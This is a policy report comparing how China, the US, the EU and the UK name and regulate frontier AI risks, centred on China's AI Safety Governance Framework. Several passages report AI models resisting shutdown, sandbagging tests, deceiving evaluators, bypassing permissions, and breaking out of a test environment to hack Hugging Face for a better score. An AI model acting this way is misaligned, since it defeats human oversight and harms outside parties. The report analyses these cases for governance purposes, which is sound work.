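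*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that the current rules mainly address content and ordinary security problems and do little to prevent catastrophes. The voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework lists weapons and loss of control as risks, but companies don't have to test for them before release. The paper recommends compulsory evaluations of catastrophic risk. It also recommends that each frontier developer commit in advance to specific safety measures if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

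Zhang and colleagues also defend the system as a foundation, because China already requires an assessment before launch, continued monitoring and a response when something goes wrong, and regulators could extend these duties to more dangerous capabilities. They regard the numerical pass marks as evidence that regulators are willing to impose standards based on capability. That goes too far, because the 90% mark measures how often a model produces prohibited content, so a model with no knowledge of chemistry could fail while one with expert knowledge passed.

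The filing system would still be useful for such tests. The CAC already receives a signed report before a public chatbot launches, so it could require a section on weapons and hacking without creating a new regulator. But it would need testers who can judge the results, and rules for models that developers use internally or publish for download.

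## How do China's official risk lists treat loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks?

China's main official list of AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework, includes loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks, but companies don't have to test for any of them. TC260, the committee behind the chatbot requirements, has published a new version each September since 2024. The first version described AI escaping human control as a distant possibility, while the third described models that had already disabled their own shutdown scripts.

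### Three versions in three years

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. Its stated aim was to build consensus on AI safety among governments, companies, researchers and individuals. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls this version a "declaration" of where governance should go, and version 2.0, from September 2025, an "instruction manual". Version 2.0 added technical measures, such as watermarks and kill switches, and more than 30 guidelines covering the stages of an AI system's life from research to daily use.

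Sheehan and Singer (2025) found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that version 2.0 covers lost jobs and catastrophic risks more fully and contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the CAC, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The main change is that AI agents and embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that an AI model controls, now have separate headings. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the reason to state television in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said that since late 2025 large models have gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what they do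 online now has effects in the physical world.

### Where each harm sits

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by their origin. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology, application risks come from people misusing it, and derivative risks are its effects on society and the environment.

| Class | Scope | Harms that belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and operating environment | Invented answers, biased decisions, models that deceive testers, interrupted supplies |
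| Application | Includes agents, embodied AI and threats to cybersecurity | Cyberattacks with or without a human attacker, help with weapons, deepfakes |
| Derivative | Social structure, the environment, culture and ethics | Job loss, heavy energy use, AI that escapes human control |

Wen and China Daily both say version 2.0 introduced the derivative class of risks, although Geopolitechs sorts the first version's risks into the same three groups. The committee's English text uses "secondary" risks in one heading and "derivative" risks in another.

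The classes overlap. Prohibited content, for example, is an inherent risk when a model learns it from bad training data or produces it because of an attacker's hidden instructions, but it is an application risk when somebody uses a working model to make a political deepfake. A crosswalk would have to map one foreign category, such as disinformation, to several Chinese entries.

Version 1.0 of the Framework mentioned job loss only vaguely, as a change in "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". In version 2.0, the drafters wrote that AI reduces the value of labour and sharply lowers demand for traditional jobs. They also worried that people who rely on AI tools could lose the ability to learn and create independently. Chin's gradual loss of control is similar to these two entries, but the Framework lists them separately from AI that escapes human control.

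### Loss of control, from forecast to incident

Versions 1.0 and 2.0 both describe loss of control by an AI that doesn't exist yet. Version 1.0 doesn't rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. Version 2.0, according to The Straits Times, adds a trigger, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also adopts the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

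Version 3.0 adds an entry under inherent risks about current models, which may take system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive their evaluators, hide what they can do or refuse instructions in order to finish a task. A box next to the entry gives examples from industry reports. Some models told to shut down edited or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others realised they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of the test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The drafters don't name a developer, but the last example resembles the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer.

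These examples cast doubt on the "circuit breakers and one-click control" that the drafters suggested for "extreme situations" in version 2.0, because these controls are of little use if the model can disable them. In version 3.0, the drafters acknowledge that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI and to trust safety tests. In the preface, they also mention AI that improves itself and write that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human prediction and control. The directors of Britain's AISI raised a similar concern with Andy Burnham.

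"Loss of control" has more than one meaning in these documents. The weapons entry in version 2.0 concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", meaning the spread of dangerous information to the wrong people. A May 2026 government policy on agents uses "operational loss of control" for agents that misbehave while working. A keyword search would group both with the risk of an AI seizing power from humans.

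### Cyberattacks with and without an attacker

Version 3.0 has three entries on cybersecurity, and the ransomware attack on the hospital illustrates each.

The first entry covers attackers, who can use AI to carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, or even to build and spread weapons that attack autonomously. The second covers defences. Software that relies on fixed rules and samples of known malware may fail against attacks that adapt. It also covers the possibility that uneven AI development between countries or organisations could upset the balance of cybersecurity capabilities.

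The third entry covers attacks that no person intends, in which an agent with a legitimate goal breaks the rules, decides by itself to attack and carries out the attack. For example, an agent told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might break into a clinic's server to find free appointments. The drafters warn that severe cases could suddenly cause widespread incidents.

This separation makes the Chinese list easier to compare with some American texts. The agent's break-in could fall under California's definition of a catastrophic risk, while the gang's attack is closer to what the NSA's secret benchmark measures. Unlike California's law, these Chinese entries set no threshold for deaths or financial damage, so a small break-in and a national blackout could both count.

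### Weapons

Version 2.0 explains how a model could help someone make a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. Developers train models on broad collections of text, which may contain the basic science. Some systems also use retrieval tools, which find outside documents and add them to the prompt. Extremists could combine these sources to learn how to design, make and use a weapon. Sheehan and Singer think this passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably includes dual-use knowledge.

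The suggested remedy was to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. This would block only one of the two routes the drafters described, because a model with retrieval tools could still find such material after training.

Open-weight models make other remedies less effective. Version 2.0 warned that such models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", and proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread from them, a countermeasure Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Version 3.0 adds that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't update every copy. Closed models get criticism too, because outsiders can't easily audit their rules. The criticism of open models applies to China's own industry, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading ones.

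Version 3.0 puts help with weapons in the application class, which covers malicious use. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary on the document, reports that version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate. A week before version 3.0 was released, China's AI regulator also flagged the risks of combining AI with biology, according to AI Safety in China.

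### How the drafters grade risks and manage agents

With dozens of risks listed, officials need a way to decide which cases deserve the most attention. In version 2.0, TC260 introduced three factors for grading a risk: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Version 3.0 keeps these factors, and its first appendix sets out the grading principles and five grades, according to OhmyNews. Regulators in each sector then write more detailed rules.

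A hospital chatbot that only gives visiting hours would rank low on all three factors, while an agent that adjusts drug doses in hundreds of hospitals would rank high on all three. But a model with expert knowledge of nerve agents and only 50 users would rank high on intelligence and low on scale. If regulators average the factors, it could receive a modest grade even though one malicious user might be enough to cause a disaster. The EU avoids this problem for its four specified risks, because a developer that has signed the Code must always assess them, however many users the model has.

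The second appendix, the longest of the three, is a management framework for AI agents. As OhmyNews describes it, an organisation gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person must approve high-risk actions. When the organisation retires an agent, it cancels its login details and shuts down any processes still running. The commentary compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure.

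These controls would help in the hospital example, because an agent that could read only the appointment system would have fewer ways into the clinic's server. They work less well against the models described in the box on shutdown scripts, which bypassed their permissions. Giving an agent an identity makes it easier to trace what it did, but people also need technical barriers that the agent can't edit.

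### Export controls as an AI risk

The most unusual entry in version 3.0 is 2.1.4(c), on supply chains. According to the entry, "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to block the global AI supply chain, which could cut off chips, software, tools and services. It doesn't name the United States, but American limits on sales of advanced chips to China are the obvious example. The entry appears under inherent risks, alongside hardware faults and software flaws.

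A sudden loss of supplies can affect safety. For example, a Chinese hospital's servers could stay unpatched if a vendor were barred from sending it updates. But export controls are another government's policy, and calling them an inherent flaw of AI is a political choice. The equivalent American concern is technology leaving the country, since Trump's June order covers its theft. A merged list would therefore name as a hazard the export controls that Washington uses to protect its technology.

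OhmyNews lists other Chinese entries that it considers missing from American documents, including illegal information that threatens China's official ideology, "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity, and "information cocoons", in which personalised recommendations cut people off from other views. The difference is smaller than the commentary suggests, because CAISI's test for Chinese state narratives addresses something similar to cognitive warfare, and NIST's 2024 list included environmental damage, which overlaps with the Chinese entry on carbon limits.

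The third appendix, on trustworthy AI, also goes beyond technical safety to include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, according to OhmyNews. When TC260 introduced the appendix in version 2.0, its first principle was that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages.

### The May 2026 policy on agents

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued opinions on the use and development of AI agents. According to The Standard, developers should improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. Users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say. The listed risks include data poisoning, manipulated algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control".

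Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary for companies, calls the opinions a policy document, though The Standard calls them "rules". Opinions in China usually direct officials and guide industry, while other laws supply the penalties. The commentary links each risk to existing duties. For example, if a customer service agent that should only look up orders issues refunds because its permissions are too broad, the company could face claims for breach of contract or penalties under data protection law, depending on the damage.

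In another example from the commentary, set in a hospital, someone contaminates a medical knowledge base, a treatment agent changes drug doses because of it, and a second agent passes the error on to many patients. The result could be as bad as the gang's attack, but the failure begins with corrupted information, and the hospital could be liable even if it never learned who was responsible.

The commentary also covers goal hijacking, which the May policy leaves companies to prevent. CAISI simulated this attack on agents built with DeepSeek's models and measured how often it succeeded.

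### What Chinese leaders say about control

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and told the authorities to pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks, two of the Framework's three classes of risk. Two months later, TC260 used nearly the same words about human control in version 3.0 of the Framework.

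Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, gave a more specific warning on 1 September, calling for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman cited version 3.0 the day after its release, when asked about American warnings that AI could escape control.

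The state security minister, Chen Yixin, ranked the dangers differently in an article for the magazine 中国网信, summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. His list of six risks starts with threats to political security, including deepfakes and automated accounts that hostile forces use to spread rumours. Cyberattack is second, and he cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI is automating attack and defence. He warns that cheaper attacks put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

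Chen's third risk is leaked secrets, partly because Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products. The fourth is foreign technology controls, the fifth is laws that can't keep up, and the sixth is AI in warfare. Loss of control isn't on his list. Chen runs an intelligence service, so he naturally looks for enemies, and an AI that acts for nobody doesn't fit that description. But his warning about American models resembles the concern behind Trump's June order, since officials in both countries fear that a rival will use AI to break into their infrastructure.

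### A priority or only a mention?

Naming a harm is the weakest of the four signs of priority, and the Framework is voluntary. Wen compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to judge companies, even though it doesn't legally bind them. He also expects companies that follow it to win users' trust. But companies don't have to follow it before release, and a provider can still file a public chatbot after an assessment that concentrates on prohibited content.

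The Framework has influenced binding rules before. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a plan for standards to implement it. China has since finalised some of them, including those for labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer therefore read the document mainly as a guide for Chinese officials and developers, even though TC260 also publishes it in English. They expected China to turn the guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

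But officials have followed up unevenly. AI Safety in China lists TC260's priorities for new standards in 2026: risk grading, companies' security capabilities, humanlike services, agent safety, guardrails and data protection. The mandatory agent standard would turn part of the Framework into law. The list does not name weapons, although work on guardrails or risk grading could cover them. AI Safety in China also reports that China's recent revision of its cybersecurity law did not create new duties for AI developers or directly address the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

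China's testing also lags. An official at a CAC technical centre said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Another expert in the same report described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Such a system could cover loss of control only if testers have methods to measure it.

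CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry that plays a central part in setting AI standards, has also named more extreme risks. According to AI Safety in China, one of its reports divides "frontier risks" in models into resistance to alignment (training a model to act as people intend) and AI that becomes self-aware. The report also proposes ranking governance measures by three factors, beginning with the severity of the harm. As a think tank, CAICT can't require developers to test for these risks.

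Version 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation the "first task". It promises research on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks but sets no capability level at which a developer must stop. A speaker interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 thought AI safety had risen "much higher on the agenda" in Beijing, but that leaders "haven't made up their mind" about it.

The label "loss of control" covers both misbehaving agents and AI that takes power from humans. Misbehaving agents are becoming a priority, since Chinese officials have written policy on them and are drafting a mandatory standard. AI that takes power is still mostly a mention; top leaders have warned about it, but there is no test for it. Cyberattacks are a clear priority for the security services, which see them mainly as a foreign threat, but AI developers have no matching duty to test their models'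 hacking skills before release. Weapons also remain a mention, despite the detailed entry in version 2.0, because no Chinese rule yet requires developers to check whether their models could help someone build one.

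## Where do the four lists agree, and where do they part?

The United States, China, the EU and the UK all name weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers of frontier AI. They respond to these dangers differently, and their lists overlap much less on political content, discrimination, jobs and dependence on foreign technology.

### The four lists side by side

The table applies the four signs of priority (naming, public testing, release conditions and penalties) to eight kinds of harm, as of December 2026. "Not listed" means the harm is missing from a government's main AI laws, orders and risk lists, though officials may still worry about it elsewhere.

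| Harm | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Named, tested; release filing and fines in California | Named; tested in part | Named, release condition, punished | Named, tested |
| Cyber offence | Named, tested; in California, filing and fines only for attacks without human oversight | Named | Named, release condition, punished | Named, tested |
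| Loss of control | Named; release filing and fines in California | Named; standard for agents in preparation | Named, release condition, punished | Named, tested |
| Manipulation and information harms | Named, as foreign influence | Named, release condition, punished (false information, AI companions) | Named, release condition, punished (large-scale manipulation) | Named, tested |
| Political content | Named, tested (Chinese party narratives); condition for federal purchases | Named, release condition, punished | Not listed | Not listed |
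| Discrimination and rights | Missing from federal lists since 2025; barred in hiring in Illinois | Named, release condition, punished (what a chatbot writes) | Named, punished (banned uses); release condition for hiring tools from December 2027 | Named in 2023; outside AISI's remit since 2025 |
| Jobs and social structure | Named in 2023, revoked in 2025 | Named | Named only as harm to "society as a whole" | Named, monitored |
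| Supply-chain dependence | Not listed | Named | Not listed | Not listed |

Some entries are weaker than they look. California's release filing, for example, can't stop a launch.

The Chinese entry for weapons is based on a benchmark from the think tank CAICT. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that CAICT tests models for hazardous chemicals, but groups them with gambling and pornography as illegal content. Such a test can show whether a model writes forbidden text, but not whether it makes a weapon easier to build than a web search would.

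Weapons, cyber offence and loss of control are the only harms that all four governments name in broadly similar terms. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, adds large-scale persuasion and calls these the four risks nobody disputes. It is roughly right that the governments name all four, but their concerns about persuasion differ. American officials worry about propaganda from rival states, the EU's Code covers models that shift the beliefs of large populations, and China's CAC regulates false information and chatbots that exploit lonely users.

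The same piece calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement, but the table gives that claim only limited support. China's compulsory assessment covers none of the harms in the first three rows. Federal testing in the United States and AISI's testing in Britain are voluntary. Part of the evidence for China is a Shanghai AI Lab policy that doesn't bind other developers.

China and the EU set the most conditions for release, but their conditions barely overlap. A developer that launched the same chatbot in Shanghai and Paris would prepare two safety files. The Chinese file would report how often the model produced prohibited content, and the European one would describe scenarios involving weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Both might mention discrimination, but the Chinese file would cover insults in the chatbot's answers, not unfair scores for job applicants.

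Britain and the EU focus on nearly the same harms but use opposite methods to address them. AISI tests models for all four of the Code's specified risks and for help with crimes such as fraud, but no law obliges developers to act on the results. The EU obliges developers to assess the risks and leaves most of the testing to them and their outside evaluators. A company selling in both places could use AISI's findings in its EU documentation.

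Only China lists dependence on foreign suppliers, and the term "supply chain" can mislead because it is used in two senses. In Mondaq's commentary on the May 2026 policy for agents, supply-chain risk means poisoned plugins, fake tools and tampered models. TC260's Framework 3.0 uses "supply chain" only for foreign governments cutting off chips, software and services, and lists flawed components separately. An American official would probably share only the worry about plugins and components.

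### What earlier studies counted

Three groups of researchers compared what governments or experts had written about AI risks up to 2024, but none examined Britain's own policies. They reached different conclusions, largely because they used different sources.

For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), Zeng and colleagues read eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They went through each document line by line, noted every risk and merged entries that meant the same thing. They did this by hand because language models might have invented risks. They ended up with 314 specific risks, such as the excessive surveillance of workers, and grouped them into 45 categories, those into 16 broader ones, and those into four.

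Of the 45 categories, the EU's texts and China's each covered 23. The American text covered 20 according to the paper's chart and 16 according to its prose. The paper reports that all three governments share seven categories (16% of the 45) but names ten (22%), including automated decisions, privacy, discrimination, misrepresentation and unfair market practices.

Those percentages understate the agreement between governments, because the 45 include categories that only companies mention. Using the figure of 20 for the United States, the shared categories make up 30% to 50% of each government's list. Neither weapons nor cyberattacks are among the ten shared categories, which matters more than the counting errors. Zeng and colleagues left out the companies' scaling policies, in which developers track dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, because they wanted rules that prohibit particular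 uses. Their categories therefore suit the misuse of a chatbot better than the abilities of an unreleased model.

They also separated what European lawmakers mention from what they require, and found that only seven of the EU's 23 categories came with mandatory requirements. Company rules were often more detailed than the law, but they too gave autonomy little coverage. Only six of the 13 sets of company policies explicitly discussed AI that operates other systems unsafely.

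Siddiqui and colleagues compared only the United States and China, and read the documents in their original languages. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They took 430 passages about risks or ways to govern AI from these documents and sorted them with an adapted version of a CSET taxonomy. Two authors separately judged how much the countries overlapped on each topic, then settled their disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant most of the material was in agreement, "moderate" meant there were also important differences, and "weak" meant most of it reflected different understandings.

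On risks, Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap on only two topics, unreliable systems and systems that give users too little information. They found moderate overlap on robustness, bias, explainability, dangerous capabilities and weak cybersecurity. They rated the overlap on privacy as weak, although Zeng and colleagues counted privacy as shared, down to details such as data breaches. The findings probably differ because Zeng and colleagues checked whether a topic appeared in each government's texts, while Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether the two sides meant the same thing by it.

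Siddiqui and colleagues used a lopsided sample. The federal executive produced 161 of the 189 American passages, with Biden's order as a major source, while companies produced 115 of the 241 Chinese passages. The study therefore partly compares the American government with Chinese industry, and a company's white paper is weak evidence of what Chinese officials put first. This was partly deliberate, because the researchers wanted to see how Chinese companies apply the rules in practice.

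In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by scientists, company leaders and officials. For China, they searched first for the usual term for artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's), then for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". Experts in both countries worried about AI that rapidly improves itself or escapes human control. Chinese officials also worried about illegal and "unhealthy" content.

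Wasil and Durgin don't claim their search was systematic. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their evidence can show that such fears exist in both countries but not how common they are. They describe the Chinese scholars who spoke of existential risk as an influential minority.

### What the newer texts have changed

Siddiqui and colleagues note that they finished their analysis before Trump revoked Biden's order. The revocation affects AIR 2024 more, because the order was its only American government text. Without it, discrimination and workers' rights largely disappear from the federal list. Zeng and colleagues had found that, of the three governments, only the American one covered harm to workers as a separate category, and that category came from the order. TC260 has since added job loss to its Framework.

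The researchers' count predates the EU's Code of Practice. A new count would add the four specified risks to the categories with binding consequences, since the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks and most large ones have chosen to do so through the Code. It would also have to include the bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material that the Omnibus added.

Chinese official texts have changed most on loss of control. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades oversight, but wrote that Americans discussed the subject far more widely. Wasil and Durgin quote one official warning from that year, in TC260's chatbot requirements, about models that deceive people or copy themselves. TC260's Framework 3.0, which is still voluntary, covers the danger at greater length. It makes preventing loss of control one of its five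 principles, names out-of-control agents as a prominent risk, and lists threats to human survival among the risks that call for prompt action.

The finding on persuasion is also dated. Siddiqui and colleagues found limited recognition of persuasion as a risk in China and much more concern in the United States, mainly in documents from AI laboratories. China has since adopted binding rules against emotional manipulation by AI companions. The US administration told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework, and the remaining federal concern is foreign propaganda.

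Chinese thinking on weapons has moved further than Chinese rules. Tsinghua University's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by non-state groups, grew out of talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. The introduction starts with terrorists and international criminal gangs gaining expertise through AI, much as American and British threat models do. One essay is about whether China and the United States can contain the risk together. But China's assessment for public chatbots still has no separate test for weapons, so Siddiqui and colleagues were right that China mostly treats dangerous knowledge as dangerous content.

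In AIR 2024, Zeng and colleagues warned that two policies can match in their broad categories and still differ in the specific risks underneath. That warning has held up better than the paper's numbers. Officials run into this problem when they try to compare incidents across borders, even when everyone agrees that something went wrong.

### One intrusion in four lists

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off. Without human instruction, its agents found an unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. China's Ministry of State Security (2026) writes in *AI开始“自己做决定”，国家安全部发出安全提醒* that the attack was part of an attempt to get a better score, and that Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find data related to the test.

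A United Nations scientific panel on AI reviewed the case in its first thematic brief in September. According to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), the panel described agents that deceived their evaluators and tried to hide their cheating.

**China.** The closest entry in Framework 3.0 is 2.2.3(c), on agents that decide to attack while pursuing a legitimate goal. TC260 puts it under cybersecurity, among the application risks. But a box under 2.1.1(d), an inherent risk covering models that behave unexpectedly, describes almost the same event. The derivative risks also include an entry for AI that escapes human control, though it seems to describe something much larger. A Chinese official counting such incidents would first need a rule for choosing between the entries.

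The Ministry of State Security called the models out of control, although its head, Chen Yixin, left loss of control off his list of six AI risks. The ministry also used the case to criticise closed models, whose workings outsiders can't inspect. It said mainstream American models couldn't process the malicious code, so investigators used a Chinese open model to trace the attack. Guangming Daily's *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* (2026) identifies the model as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and says it helped stop the attack. If the ministry's explanation is right, safeguards meant to prevent cyber offence hindered the defenders.

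**The European Union.** A company that has signed the Code could class the event as cyber offence, because the harm was an attack on a computer system, or as loss of control, because nobody directed the attack. Loss of control seems the better fit, because the Code's description of cyber offence mostly concerns models that enable large, sophisticated attacks, while deception is one of its examples of how people could lose control.

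The choice matters less in Europe than it would elsewhere, because signatories must assess both risks. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on what happened, regardless of the cause, and signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the authorities within five days. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July, because its power to fine model developers began on 2 August.

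**The United Kingdom.** AISI studies this kind of behaviour mainly as a problem of autonomy and control. On 4 August it reported on 122 test runs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Guangming Daily, the models took unauthorised actions in ten of the runs (about 8%), with 19 violations in all. The most serious was the attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which AISI handled as a security incident. The researchers therefore saw it as loss of control, while the people who had to stop it saw a security breach. British law had no AI-specific penalty for either.

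**The United States.** The intrusion resembles two of the three pathways to catastrophe in California's law, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer. It fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it was not a catastrophe under the law. The state also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. GCSP notes that these include some loss-of-control events, but it is less clear that they include a break-in that injured nobody.

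The federal texts that fit best came later. The Accord's signatories promised in September to prevent unintended hacking, and the agencies' voluntary practices for incidents during testing followed in October. State prosecutors have gone further. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, and joined more than 20 other attorneys general who urged Congress to regulate large AI models. Bonta argued that developers must make sure their models don't "perpetrate or enable" cyberattacks, including during testing. His wording covers both an agent that attacks by itself and a criminal who uses a model, so he doesn't need to choose between cyber offence and loss of control.

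Experts differ on how much to blame the models. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told Guangming Daily that OpenAI had failed to control its own test, and that the warnings about the model's hacking skill advertised it. Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, put more weight on the model's behaviour. In Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作* (2026), he describes the case as AI doing damage without malice, simply to finish a task.

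Both can be right. A careless test explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. A list that allowed only one cause per incident would leave out part of the explanation.

A severity scale would also help. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a taxonomy with three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. People stopped the agents, so the intrusion was not a strict loss of control. Whether it was a deviation or a bounded loss of control depends on how much damage the latter requires, and none of the four governments has set that threshold for this sort of event. Zhang sees a similar difficulty in deciding when an accident is serious enough for one country to notify another.

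If each government published the number of loss-of-control incidents it recorded in 2026, the totals would differ even with the same events investigated and every fact agreed. AISI would probably count the intrusion into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might classify it as a cybersecurity incident, a European company could classify it either way, and California might not count it as a catastrophe.

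### False answers and forbidden answers

All four governments would call the intrusion harmful, whatever heading they put it under, but they wouldn't all say the same about a chatbot's political answers.

If a chatbot accurately describes a historical event that the Chinese Communist Party censors, that answer could count against the model in its release assessment in China. The US, the EU and the UK don't treat such an answer as a harm. In the US, CAISI might instead mark down a model that gave the party's version.

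The lists differ on false answers, such as a chatbot telling voters the wrong election date. China's list has an entry for false information. American officials buying a chatbot could object under the "objective truth" rule, but CAISI's published test covers Chinese party narratives, not ordinary mistakes. The EU Code's description of manipulation includes damage to democratic processes, so an EU developer might consider the error among its other possible risks. But an unintentional mistake isn't manipulation, and the developer could decide that the risk isn't systemic. The UK's AISI studies deception and influence, but it doesn't check chatbots for wrong dates.

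China's Ministry of State Security warned about runaway agents and false stories about government policy in the same notice. Its job is to protect the state, and both are threats to it. After describing how agents broke into Hugging Face, the notice told readers to treat official announcements as the authority on state policy and not to share unverified AI content, in case they helped spread a rumour. It also advised them to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin.

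OhmyNews writes that Americans fear technology that escapes human control, while the Chinese government fears technology that escapes the order of state and society. This contrast is useful for political content but too simple for the rest of the table. China's TC260 now writes about models that disable their own shutdown scripts, and CAISI in the US scores chatbots on their politics.

Officials could settle the Hugging Face case with a rule, for example, that an attack nobody ordered always counts as loss of control, with a note that it also breached a computer system. No such rule would settle the case of the accurate answer about a censored event. A table matching China's 31 risks to the Code's four specified ones would have to leave the row for inciting subversion blank.

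## Why do the four governments rank harms differently?

Legal powers, business, rivalry and domestic politics all help explain why the four governments rank harms differently. Legal powers best explain the differences over political content and discrimination, which will probably last. The difference over loss of control is more likely to shrink, because Chinese developers have begun to see the behaviour that worries American developers.

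| Explanation | Differences it explains best | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Political content, discrimination | They last until lawmakers change the law |
| Position in the race | Loss of control | They shrink as Chinese models improve |
| Industrial interest | Treatment of open-weight models | They shrink if companies in both countries release models the same way |
| Rivalry | Foreign propaganda, supply chains | They last while the US and China compete |
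| Politics at home | Discrimination in US federal lists | They widen or narrow suddenly |

### Legal power

Regulators find it easiest to act on harms that their existing powers cover. China's CAC began as a regulator of online content, and it later treated chatbots' answers as content too. The EU passed the AI Act mainly under its power to regulate the internal market and leaves national security to its member states, so the Act regulates products and protects rights. In the United States, the First Amendment allows CAISI to measure a chatbot's political leanings but prevents Congress from banning most of what the chatbot writes.

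The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives this account some support. It describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that Beijing's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users. The rules don't require frontier developers to assess risks based on what a model can do. One would expect such rules from a content regulator, which can judge an answer without knowing how capable the model is.

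But the law leaves governments a lot of choice. Biden and Trump governed under the same Constitution, but only Biden's list covered discrimination. The British Parliament can legislate on almost any subject, yet it has passed no frontier AI law. The CAC now regulates emotional dependence on AI companions and oversees the drafting of a standard for agents, both of which go beyond its original role.

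Chinese officials recently announced plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI, according to Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. If the law covers models before companies turn them into public services, regulators could require tests for weapons knowledge, but they would be unlikely to drop the political questions.

### Position in the race

On 17 September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered a different explanation to reporters in Shanghai. He said American developers have so much computing power that they may see a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. Chinese companies, he said, might need to speed up until they "could also feel the risks" (The Standard, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*). He also called for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier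 of equipment for training advanced models, so it has an interest in faster development.

Some Chinese engineers share his premise. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that researchers at leading Chinese laboratories believe they are months or more behind the Americans, and that some see an existential threat as distant. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, told the reporters that staff at American laboratories may see more dangerous things. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating effects on society. Better models would not automatically change that culture.

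If Xu is right, Chinese developers should worry about the same things as American ones once their models improve. Several did move in that direction in the autumn of 2026. Thorbecke lists the changes:

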